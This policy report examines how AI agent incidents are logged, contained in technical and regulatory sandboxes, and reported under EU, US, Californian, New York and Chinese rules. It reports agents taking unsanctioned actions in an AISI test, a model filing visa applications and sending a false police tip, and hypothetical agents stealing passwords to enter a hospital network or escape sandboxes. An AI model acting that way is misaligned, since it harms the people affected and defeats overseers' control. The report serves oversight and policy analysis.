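None of these duties applies yet, because the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the three articles without changing them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also exempts most pre-market testing, so Article 12 would not have covered AISI's July test even if the article had been in force.

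### Who can see the logs

An authority can obtain a provider's logs under Article 21 by making a reasoned request, and must keep them confidential. The Omnibus gave the EU AI Office further powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can order a company to give access to its system and to preserve data, and its inspectors can enter business premises and copy records. A preservation order could stop a company from deleting logs after six months, but the Office first has to know there is something to preserve. Article 21 does not give a business access to the logs of somebody else's agent that has entered its network.

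Companies often can't see all the relevant logs either. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended NIST's workshop in May 2026, and NIST later summarised their discussions in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants found that model developers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records a customer needs after an incident. The shop, for example, might have its own payment records while the model's developer has the prompts and tool calls. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to supply evidence. A large government department can probably negotiate such terms, but a small shop will usually have to accept the developer's standard contract.

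Opening logs to everyone would carry serious risks. A complete log of the refund agent would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, some of them about medical products. It could also expose instructions a company has spent months refining, and a rival could use a model's written reasoning to train its own model. Logs of hacking tests may include working attacks. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

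Companies can ease this conflict by splitting the log. Security staff would routinely see times, tool names, credentials and refusals, while the full text stayed in an encrypted store that people could open only for a stated reason, with every access recorded by name. Privacy and trade secrets are good reasons to limit who reads the full text and how long it is kept, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an investigator after a serious incident, because a regulator bound by confidentiality can read a prompt without publishing it.

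### Evidence is no alarm

In AISI's July test, records of the agents' first unsanctioned actions went unused for about three days. Staff reviewed them only because a separate security monitor had raised an alarm.

No person can read everything a busy agent writes, so companies use software, often another AI model, to look for problems. OpenAI monitors Astra this way whenever outside customers use it with tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Choosing what to flag is also difficult. If the shop's agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff have 50 false alarms to check each day, along with any real ones. A less sensitive monitor would save them work but could miss the theft.

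The workshop also found gaps in current monitoring. Traditional tools cover networks, devices and accounts, and may miss a hidden command in a customer's message, a change in the model's behaviour or an agent exceeding its permissions. Participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning data about how the model reaches its decisions, although Astra's results suggest that written reasoning can't be the only source. They also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, in which case the monitor has to be able to pause the agent automatically.

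NIST plans to examine how logging should change and may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover events in a model's life, the origin of data and evidence for investigators. It also plans AI-specific changes to its incident-response guide, SP 800-61. Neither plan has a deadline. A NIST report from March 2026 had already found that logs were fragmented across different computer systems and that monitoring tools had no widely accepted standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

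European law comes closer to requiring someone to read the logs. Under Article 26, deployers will have to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. But the article doesn't say how often deployers must check the system or how quickly they must detect a problem. If the instructions require only a monthly check, a deployer could comply fully and still discover the theft four weeks late.

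## What do the two kinds of sandbox contribute?

A log can show what an agent did, but it doesn't stop the agent. A technical sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, even when nobody is monitoring it. A regulatory sandbox limits a company's legal risk when it tests a new product, and lets a regulator observe the test.

### How a technical sandbox contains an agent

Isolation means nothing inside the test environment can reach anything the test must not affect. For the online shop's refund agent, it means the copy of the payment system can't reach the bank.

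The model usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this setup in a set of free tools that the institute released in August 2025. When the model issues a command, AISI's testing software, Inspect, passes it into the sandbox to run and returns the result. The sandbox therefore confines the agent's actions, and Inspect controls from outside which commands go in. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from within the sandbox.

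AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the agent may use and whether it may run code), host (whether it can escape its test machine into the computer running it) and network (which outside systems it can reach). A tester can be strict on one axis and lax on another. In its July 2026 test, AISI protected its own systems with virtual machines but left the internet connected, so strangers on GitHub had less protection than AISI did.

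The toolkit offers different strengths of isolation. Two of its three add-ons run commands in containers, separate compartments that share the core of one operating system. The third uses virtual machines, simulated computers that each have their own operating system, and AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers. AISI has helped the US government's testing centre and two other groups that test advanced models, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its tools. Sharing tools makes it easier for testers in different countries to compare their precautions, but a flaw in the tools could affect all the testers.

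The Vanguard USA lists further controls that the joint US guidance of October 2026 recommends, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and send money, but it does not need to read staff passwords or change its own spending cap. Withholding that access leaves it less to misuse if it misbehaves.

Another is an allowlist, a list of the only network destinations an agent may contact. A list of forbidden destinations would be weaker because it would leave open every harmful one that nobody had thought of. But an allowlist can't separate good and bad uses of the same site, such as GitHub, where programmers both download and publish code. The guidance therefore recommends sending permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, a checkpoint where software can inspect and record it. A well-designed gateway might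 let the agent download code but stop it from posting any.

The guidance also recommends single-use machines, which the tester deletes after one run so that the next agent starts clean. Deleting a machine doesn't remove traces outside the sandbox, such as the public messages that one agent left for others in AISI's July test, and it can destroy evidence. Under the same guidance, companies should preserve test environments as far as an investigation needs them, so testers have to copy the logs off each machine and keep any machine on which something went wrong.

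Several barriers are much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent tries to escape in 1% of runs and that each of two barriers stops 95% of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, an agent escapes in one run in 40,000. If a single configuration error disables both, every attempt succeeds and an agent escapes in one run in 100. Over 140,000 runs, roughly the number in Anthropic's first search of its records, there would be three or four escapes with independent barriers and 1,400 with both disabled.

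For this reason, the guidance tells companies to attack their own controls before relying on them, and to check that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. It also suggests placing canaries, traps that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits. The shop could plant a fake administrator password that no legitimate refund would require. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes, but companies don't have to follow it.

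### Realism and its price

The safest sandbox for the refund agent would have no customers, bank or internet, but it would reveal little about how the agent handles an angry customer or a web page that contains a hidden command. The more real elements the shop adds, the more it learns and the more harm a failure can do. A mistaken refund loses no money when the complaints are invented and the payment system is a copy, but an agent with a live email account can deceive real people, and one with a real bank account can lose real money.

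AISI built its own tools partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some ran code securely but cut the agent off from files or the internet, so they were of little use for testing long tasks. A model can also more easily recognise a bare environment as a test.

As a compromise, testers can copy the tools and web pages an agent will need into the sandbox before the run. This takes a lot of work, and testers have to guess correctly what the agent will need. AISI says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be and whether it will pursue goals that its developers did not intend.

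The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose how strong the sandbox should be. In its Engineering Playbook, a June 2026 guide to building evaluation systems, AISI advises testers to match containment to the risk of the work. But the risk depends partly on what the model can do, which the evaluation is meant to establish. A tester who underestimates a model will put it in too weak a sandbox. It seems wiser to start with strict isolation and add real connections one at a time, although a few runs without incident at one stage would be weak evidence that the next is safe.

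### How the EU's regulatory sandboxes work

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which it may share with other countries. Under Article 57, in the amended text of the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, these must be running by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed this deadline by a year from 2 August 2026. Companies can choose whether to take part.

Suppose a start-up has built a tool that ranks job applicants, which the EU AI Act would normally treat as high-risk, and applies to the national authority to join a regulatory sandbox. *Article 58* of the Act requires the Commission's detailed rules to guarantee a decision within three months and free entry for small firms, apart from exceptional costs. Those rules came out in November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, and the text is available on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. According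 to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, applicants have to show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since it was.

The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. If the start-up wants to test the tool on real applicants, the plan must cover that too, and both sides must agree on safeguards for the applicants' rights.

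During the test the authority gives advice and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, it can suspend or end the test, and it has to tell the EU AI Office. This is more power than many testing bodies have. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in these jurisdictions had the power to act on their findings.

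At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, what happened and what both sides learned. The start-up can use the report to help show that its tool complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account". The Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, may read the report only if the start-up agrees. The report can be published only if both the start-up and the authority agree. A company can therefore withhold its report, and it has most reason to do so when a test went badly, which is when other regulators would be most interested in reading it.

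If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. The start-up remains liable for damage to other people, so an applicant whom the tool unlawfully rejected could still sue. This arrangement is reasonable, because a company that feared a fine would have good reason to hide its product's faults from the authority that could help fix them. But an authority that has spent months improving a product may later find it hard to judge that product severely.

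Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems of substantial public interest, in fields such as health and transport. They must keep the data in a separate, isolated environment that only authorised people can access. The law therefore requires a form of technical isolation inside a regulatory sandbox, but this isolation protects the data and doesn't confine the AI system.

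### Cooperation across borders, and how many are running

Article 57 requires authorities to design sandboxes that support cooperation between countries. Taking part in one country's sandbox must also have the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a start-up doesn't have to repeat the process in all 27 member states. This may also encourage companies to choose less strict authorities. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, warns of this risk and warns that authorities will have unequal resources. Common rules should reduce the differences on paper, but they won't give smaller authorities more technical staff.

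The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises directly. That would be the most natural place for products that the leading developers build on their own models. In December 2026 the member states agreed on a further, non-binding recommendation about sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that it encourages cross-border sandboxes, with agreements on how authorities would share responsibility, and calls for procedures to stop harmful experiments. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. Those aims are worthwhile but have little to do with catching dangerous failures.

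Few of these sandboxes exist yet. The usual count comes from *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025). As Marcelin reports it, in August 2025 only Spain had one running, five countries were setting theirs up and 16 had announced no plans. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) still put the number at one in July 2026, though that may be the older figure. Some countries may have opened theirs since, but the extra year has removed much of the pressure to hurry.

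### What regulators have learned

The best European evidence so far comes from Spain, whose sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December the Spanish authority used what it had learned to publish guidelines on complying with the AI Act, which companies that never entered the sandbox can also use. Twelve systems are enough to find out which rules confuse people, but far too few to reveal a rare failure. If one system in 50 had a serious hidden fault, a group of 12 would have a 78% chance of containing none.

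Outside the EU, Britain and Norway had set up regulatory sandboxes for AI products by 2022, according to Marcelin. In Norway, the data protection authority runs the sandbox, helps organisations make their AI projects comply with privacy law, and publishes reports on completed projects. Other regulators can learn from those reports without asking each company for permission.

Financial regulators have more experience, since Britain created the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Studies that Marcelin cites suggest that these sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in the sector. The OECD found in 2020 that sandboxes may help regulators talk to new companies. The World Bank saw similar benefits but warned that extra paperwork and a shortage of staff could outweigh them.

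This evidence is encouraging about learning but weak on safety. More investment shows that investors felt more confident, but it doesn't measure harm to customers. Regulators also choose which firms enter, and investors might have backed those firms anyway.

### Does a sandbox count as oversight?

Because the two kinds of sandbox share a name, it is easy to credit one with the strengths of the other. Newmoney, a Greek business news site, explained the EU's new rules as a way to examine unknown or potentially dangerous systems in an isolated digital environment, which describes a technical sandbox. A regulatory sandbox may not isolate anything. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says such a sandbox can be physical, digital or both, and can include tests in real conditions.

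| | Technical sandbox | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To contain a system during a test | To help a company comply and a regulator learn |
| Who runs it | The developer or an outside evaluator | A public authority, under a plan agreed with the company |
| What it protects | Systems and people outside the test | People affected by the trial, through agreed safeguards, and the company from some fines |
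| What record it leaves | Logs of commands and network traffic, if the tester keeps them | A sandbox plan, an exit report and the authority's annual reports |
| How it fails | An agent reaches something it should not | Risky products stay out, or the supervisor misses a fault |

A technical sandbox alone doesn't count as oversight. If nobody read the logs, an agent could spend all night trying to steal passwords inside a perfectly sealed environment without anyone knowing. Containment is still useful because a blocked attack needs no emergency response. Blocked attempts are also near misses worth studying, but a technical sandbox has no built-in way to report them to an overseer.

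A regulatory sandbox has a better claim to count as oversight, since an official watches the system and can stop the test. Recital 139 of the EU AI Act lists better oversight and understanding of emerging risks among the aims of these sandboxes. But they cover only developers who volunteer, for a limited time and mostly before their products go on sale, so a developer that expects trouble can stay out. The timetable also suits ordinary products better than the most advanced models, because an authority may take three months to answer an application, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

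Neither kind is designed to warn another country quickly. Suppose a regulatory sandbox opens in August 2027, and in October the job-ranking tool starts rejecting every applicant over 50. If the start-up fixes the fault within a week and the authority never suspends the test, Article 57 doesn't require the authority to alert anyone at the time. The incident might first appear in the authority's annual report, which is due from August 2028, ten months later. The authority must put at least a summary of that report online. If employers in Canada use a similar tool, a regulator there could learn about the fault from the summary, provided the summary mentions it and someone in Canada looks for it.

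## What must be reported after an AI incident, to whom and how fast?

If the online shop's refund agent paid 40,000 euros to strangers overnight, none of the main AI reporting laws would require anyone to report it. The agent isn't a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, and the American state laws deal with much larger disasters. These laws set deadlines, some as short as 24 hours, but a deadline starts only when an event fits the law's definition of an incident and the company responsible has noticed it.

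### The main reporting rules

The EU has two sets of incident-reporting rules. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers the most powerful models that developers build such systems on. The Code is voluntary, but it explains how to meet a binding duty under Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days for these reports.

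California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), the law counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

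China's tightest deadlines come from cybersecurity law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who operates a network. They would require a report if an AI agent did enough damage to a network, but not if it gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
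|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | Provider of a high-risk system to the authority of the member state where it happened | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that signed the Code to the EU AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
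| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | Large frontier developer to a new state office | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity measures | A network incident above a set severity | Network operator to its regulator, the police or the Cyberspace Administration | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator |
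| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses, by each company's own criteria | Developer to CAISSI and an NSA centre | None |

The rules also differ in what happens to a company that says nothing, and in whether they already apply:

| Rules | Near misses | Penalty for not reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Set by each member state | In practice, from December 2027 |
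| EU Code of Practice | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the duty behind the Code | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Only some deception | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only some deception | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity measures | No | Fines, heavier if concealment led to serious harm | November 2025 |
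| US federal guidance | Yes | None | Voluntary |

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it will have almost no effect until December 2027 at the earliest. It covers only high-risk systems, and although the Omnibus did not change the article itself, it postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The Code's duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, so Europe currently requires the developers of the largest models to report incidents, but not most companies that build products with those models.

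### When the deadline starts

Reporting deadlines begin only after someone notices the incident. Under Article 73 the deadline runs from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, under SB 53 from when the developer discovers it, and under RAISE from when the developer determines that it took place. A company that takes 60 days to discover an incident can therefore lawfully report it to California 15 days later, on day 75. Detection can take that long. Anthropic took about two months to detect a false homicide tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

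Better software would shorten the wait but not eliminate it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting duty that depends on the developer's awareness therefore depends partly on whether customers and members of the public complain, and whether their complaints reach someone who understands them.

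Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. Under the Code, a provider should send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These provisions largely address the Frontier Model Forum's concern about rushed analysis, at least in Europe.

According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), the American laws specify that developers must report incidents "but not what investigation follows or what evidence they must keep". By the time a California official receives a report on day 15, the developer may have replaced the model and deleted the logs, unless another rule required it to keep them. Article 73 is stricter. The provider must investigate without delay and, until it has told the authorities, may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search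 for causes.

Reports are mostly confidential. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, beginning in 2027. The AI Act requires European authorities to protect trade secrets. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to write frankly, but a rival developer whose model has the same fault may learn nothing from the report.

### What the White House demanded on 9 October

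On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The task force called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". Earlier that day, Anthropic had told the task force's leaders about past incidents, including 20 visa applications that a model being tested had filed on the State Department's public website.

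*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full. The statement doesn't define an incident, say which office companies should report to, set a penalty or cite a statute. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" would include every case of a customer tricking a chatbot into swearing. The only instrument the statement mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading American developers, presumably the White House Accord of 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes the Accord as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. A voluntary document can't create a legal duty for its signatories, much less for "all companies", whom the statement also addresses.

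Officials' next steps fit this reading. Within a week, according to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Such a process therefore cannot have existed on the 9th. The federal guidance, which came out the following day, was voluntary. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, gave the visa applications as an example of why it was *considering* mandatory reporting. In early November, Michael promised to publish all the laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

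The statement was therefore a political demand. A company that stayed silent would have broken no federal rule on AI incidents, though it might have broken other laws. Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, also helps lead the task force. Few developers would ignore a demand from people with that much influence over their business. But the demand came without a definition, so each company decides what counts, and the less serious an incident looks from the inside, the more easily the company can exclude it.

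By 12 November, when the task force met, the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives, but published accounts of the meeting disagree on who would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for the companies that suffer attacks. But Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials wanted agencies to limit liability for twelve months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report. If an AI agent robbed a bank, that relief would protect the agent's developer, whereas the relief in the other two accounts would protect the bank.

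Michael also told the meeting about progress on national reporting standards, but legislation is further off. *United States*, Tam's overview from late November, notes that several bills in Congress would require incident reports but none has become law. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft would also override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Meanwhile, California's governor published recommendations in November to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If Congress adopted a draft like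 Anthropic's, California might lose its current reporting law before it could expand it.

### A hospital in a third country

Suppose a French distributor of medical supplies uses an AI agent to keep its customers stocked. The agent runs on a frontier model from a large Californian developer that has signed the EU Code. One Monday in December 2026, the agent fails to place an order with a hospital in Switzerland. It finds a staff password, enters the hospital's network to fix the problem and changes a setting that takes patient records offline for two days. Nobody told it to do any of this. By noon on Monday, the hospital, the distributor and the developer all know roughly what has happened.

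Which reports are required depends heavily on whether anyone is hurt. In the milder version of the incident, doctors postpone forty operations and no patient suffers lasting harm. In the worse version, a patient is seriously injured because staff can't see her allergy record.

| Deadline | Report | Nobody injured | A patient seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Developer to the US government | Expected, but no statute requires it | The same |
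| 24 hours | Hospital to Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre | Due if the event is a "cyberattack" | The same |
| 24 hours | Developer to an appropriate authority, under SB 53 | Not due | Due if lives are still at risk |
| 2 days | Developer to the EU AI Office, for disrupted infrastructure | Due only if the disruption is irreversible | The same |
| 72 hours | Distributor to the French data protection authority | Due only if personal data in its care leaked | The same |
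| 72 hours | Developer to New York, under RAISE | Not due | Due from January 2027 |
| 15 days | Developer to California, under SB 53 | Not due | Due |
| 15 days | Developer to the EU AI Office, for harm to health | Not due | Due |
| Never | Distributor to any AI regulator | No duty | No duty |

In the milder version, the only report that a law requires is possibly the hospital's, and the hospital knows less than anyone about the agent. Even that report may not be required. Since April 2025, Swiss law has required hospitals to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, but it defines a cyberattack as an incident that someone caused deliberately. It is unclear whether that covers an agent that steals a password when no person wanted it to. In practice, the hospital would see an intruder in its network and report an attack before it knew that the intruder was an AI agent, which is probably the best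 outcome.

The two-day European deadline applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible, though it looks designed for this case. An outage that technicians repair by Wednesday is hard to call irreversible. On Monday the developer can't know whether the damage will be permanent, so the two days might pass before the developer knows whether the deadline applied.

California's 24-hour rule has a similar flaw. A developer must warn an authority of imminent danger only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident, and a loss of control counts only once someone has died or been injured. If a hospital's patient records vanish, its patients are in obvious danger, but the rule doesn't apply until one of them is harmed. The developer could also argue that its customer lost control of the agent and that it never lost control of the model.

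Article 73 would not help even if it already applied. A stock-ordering agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system, and the report would go to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, but the hospital is in Switzerland, which is not a member state. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, but only for incidents that significantly affect a company's own services, and the distributor's services were working normally. The French firm chose the agent, gave it its task and could switch it off, but it would not have to file an AI incident report with anyone.

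No rule in the table requires the developer or the distributor to tell the Swiss government what the agent was, which model version it used or whether copies of it were working in other hospitals. A government can pass such facts to another government only if someone has reported them to it. Whether it should pass them on is a separate question about escalation.

### Countries with no frontier developer

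Switzerland's position is common. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer and found that reporting duties for general-purpose AI mostly come from existing rules for other fields, such as cybersecurity law. The duties therefore fall on those the older rules already covered, usually a bank, platform or hospital that uses AI, and seldom on the company that built the model. Four in five of the public bodies in the study had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

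Using an existing office for AI incident reports has advantages because it already has staff and companies know how to reach it. But each office's deadline runs from a different event. If one country relies on a data protection authority that counts 72 hours from awareness of a leak, and another relies on a cybersecurity agency that counts 24 hours from discovery of an attack, the shorter deadline doesn't mean the second country oversees AI more closely. If an AI failure involves neither a leak nor an attack, both countries may have no deadline for reporting it.

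The rules also have weak legal force. Only 22% of the provisions the study mapped, across reporting and three other areas of oversight, are in binding law. Three out of four binding laws don't define general-purpose AI. The EU is one of the twenty jurisdictions, so the rules in the other nineteen are probably weaker than the average suggests.

Schwab and colleagues also found three gaps in these countries that Gomez and others had earlier identified in California's and the EU's laws. Neither law requires reports of near misses, allows a case to be escalated because the harm would be irreversible, or combines related incidents that are each too small to report. The last gap matters particularly for AI failures, because one model can make the same mistake in many places at once. If a faulty update led refund agents in 500 shops to overcharge 100 customers each by 40 euros, each shop would have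 a 4,000-euro problem and might fix it without reporting it. The total loss would be two million euros, and no authority would have a reason to look for it.

### One system, one cause

Incidents are even harder to report when several AI systems cause them together. Critics objected that the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 assumed a single system and a single cause, although some of the most serious risks come from interactions between systems.

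A small change to the hospital case illustrates the concern. Suppose the distributor's agent never enters the network and only sends far more orders than usual. The hospital's own delivery agent responds by cancelling other suppliers' orders to free up storage space. Each agent responds sensibly to the other's messages, but by evening the hospital has 9,000 boxes of gloves and no anaesthetic. Each provider can examine its own system and truthfully report that it worked as designed.

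Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If two providers each see only half of an exchange between their systems, both may decide that a link is unlikely. Even if they suspect one, they would need both sets of logs to reconstruct what happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of today's agents may not support such a reconstruction.

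The critics are right about the assumption, but the Act gives regulators more discretion than they might expect. A serious incident includes harm that a system leads to indirectly, and a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is a much lower standard than proof, so a firm authority could insist that both providers report. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident they hear about, so the Commission could in principle notice that two reports describe the same event. Guidance could explicitly tell providers to report when their system was one of several likely causes. But guidance can't amend the Act, which assigns every duty to the provider of one particular system and doesn't require anyone to explain how two systems interacted.

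The same problem affects how incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unresolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The visa applications could be one incident because one fault caused them, two because they came in May and August, or twenty if each application counts separately.

### What public databases can count

Journalists and the public also record AI failures, and most of the figures people quote come from two collections of their reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches reputable news media for reports of harm.

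The database and the OECD define an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues quote the database's definition, "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has happened, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. The refund agent's blocked transfer of 40,000 euros could be an incident under the database's definition but would be only a hazard under the OECD's.

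The OECD has also tried to standardise what a report contains. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, covering details such as the harm, the people affected, the sector and the AI model. The OECD intends it as a benchmark for all countries, but it sets no deadlines and imposes no duties. With it, a regulator in Canada could find the facts in the expected places in a French report. This is the closest anyone has come to the shared definitions that a joint system needs. However, the AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE each have their own narrower reporting triggers, so France and California could use the same fields and still disagree about which events must be reported.

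Classification is less of a problem. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several ways of sorting incidents, such as by cause and by type of harm, can usefully coexist. The AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. A researcher counting the incidents caused by a particular technical fault would first have to classify many of the cases.

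The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. It is tempting to read this as AI becoming 55% more dangerous, but the number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records

The database counts only recorded incidents. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the recorded share stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22%. If use stayed level and the recorded share rose from 10% to 15.5% because editors had become more interested in AI, incidents per use did not change. Both explanations fit the figures. Schwab and colleagues, who cite them, treat such counts as an indicator of a rising pattern, not a complete picture.

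Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents a list has missed by comparing it with a second list. If one database held 300 incidents, another held 200 and 60 were in both, the first would contain 30% of the second's incidents. If it also contained 30% of all incidents, there would be about 1,000 in total. But this method works only if the lists are independent, and both of these databases depend heavily on the news. Incidents that newspapers cover are likely to appear in both databases and those they don't cover are likely to appear in neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small.

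News coverage also misses the failures that matter most for advanced AI. A reporter can find a deepfake or a car crash, but an agent that raises its own spending cap inside a company's network leaves nothing for the public to see. Databases can show that a kind of failure is possible and give evaluators ideas for tests. Only mandatory reporting, combined with figures on how much people use each system, could show whether that failure is becoming more common.

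### Blame and candour

The AI laws that require incident reports mostly don't cover near misses. Some US guidance does, but it is voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries treat them as a routine part of detection. Aviation's experience suggests how such a system might work.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to other airlines.

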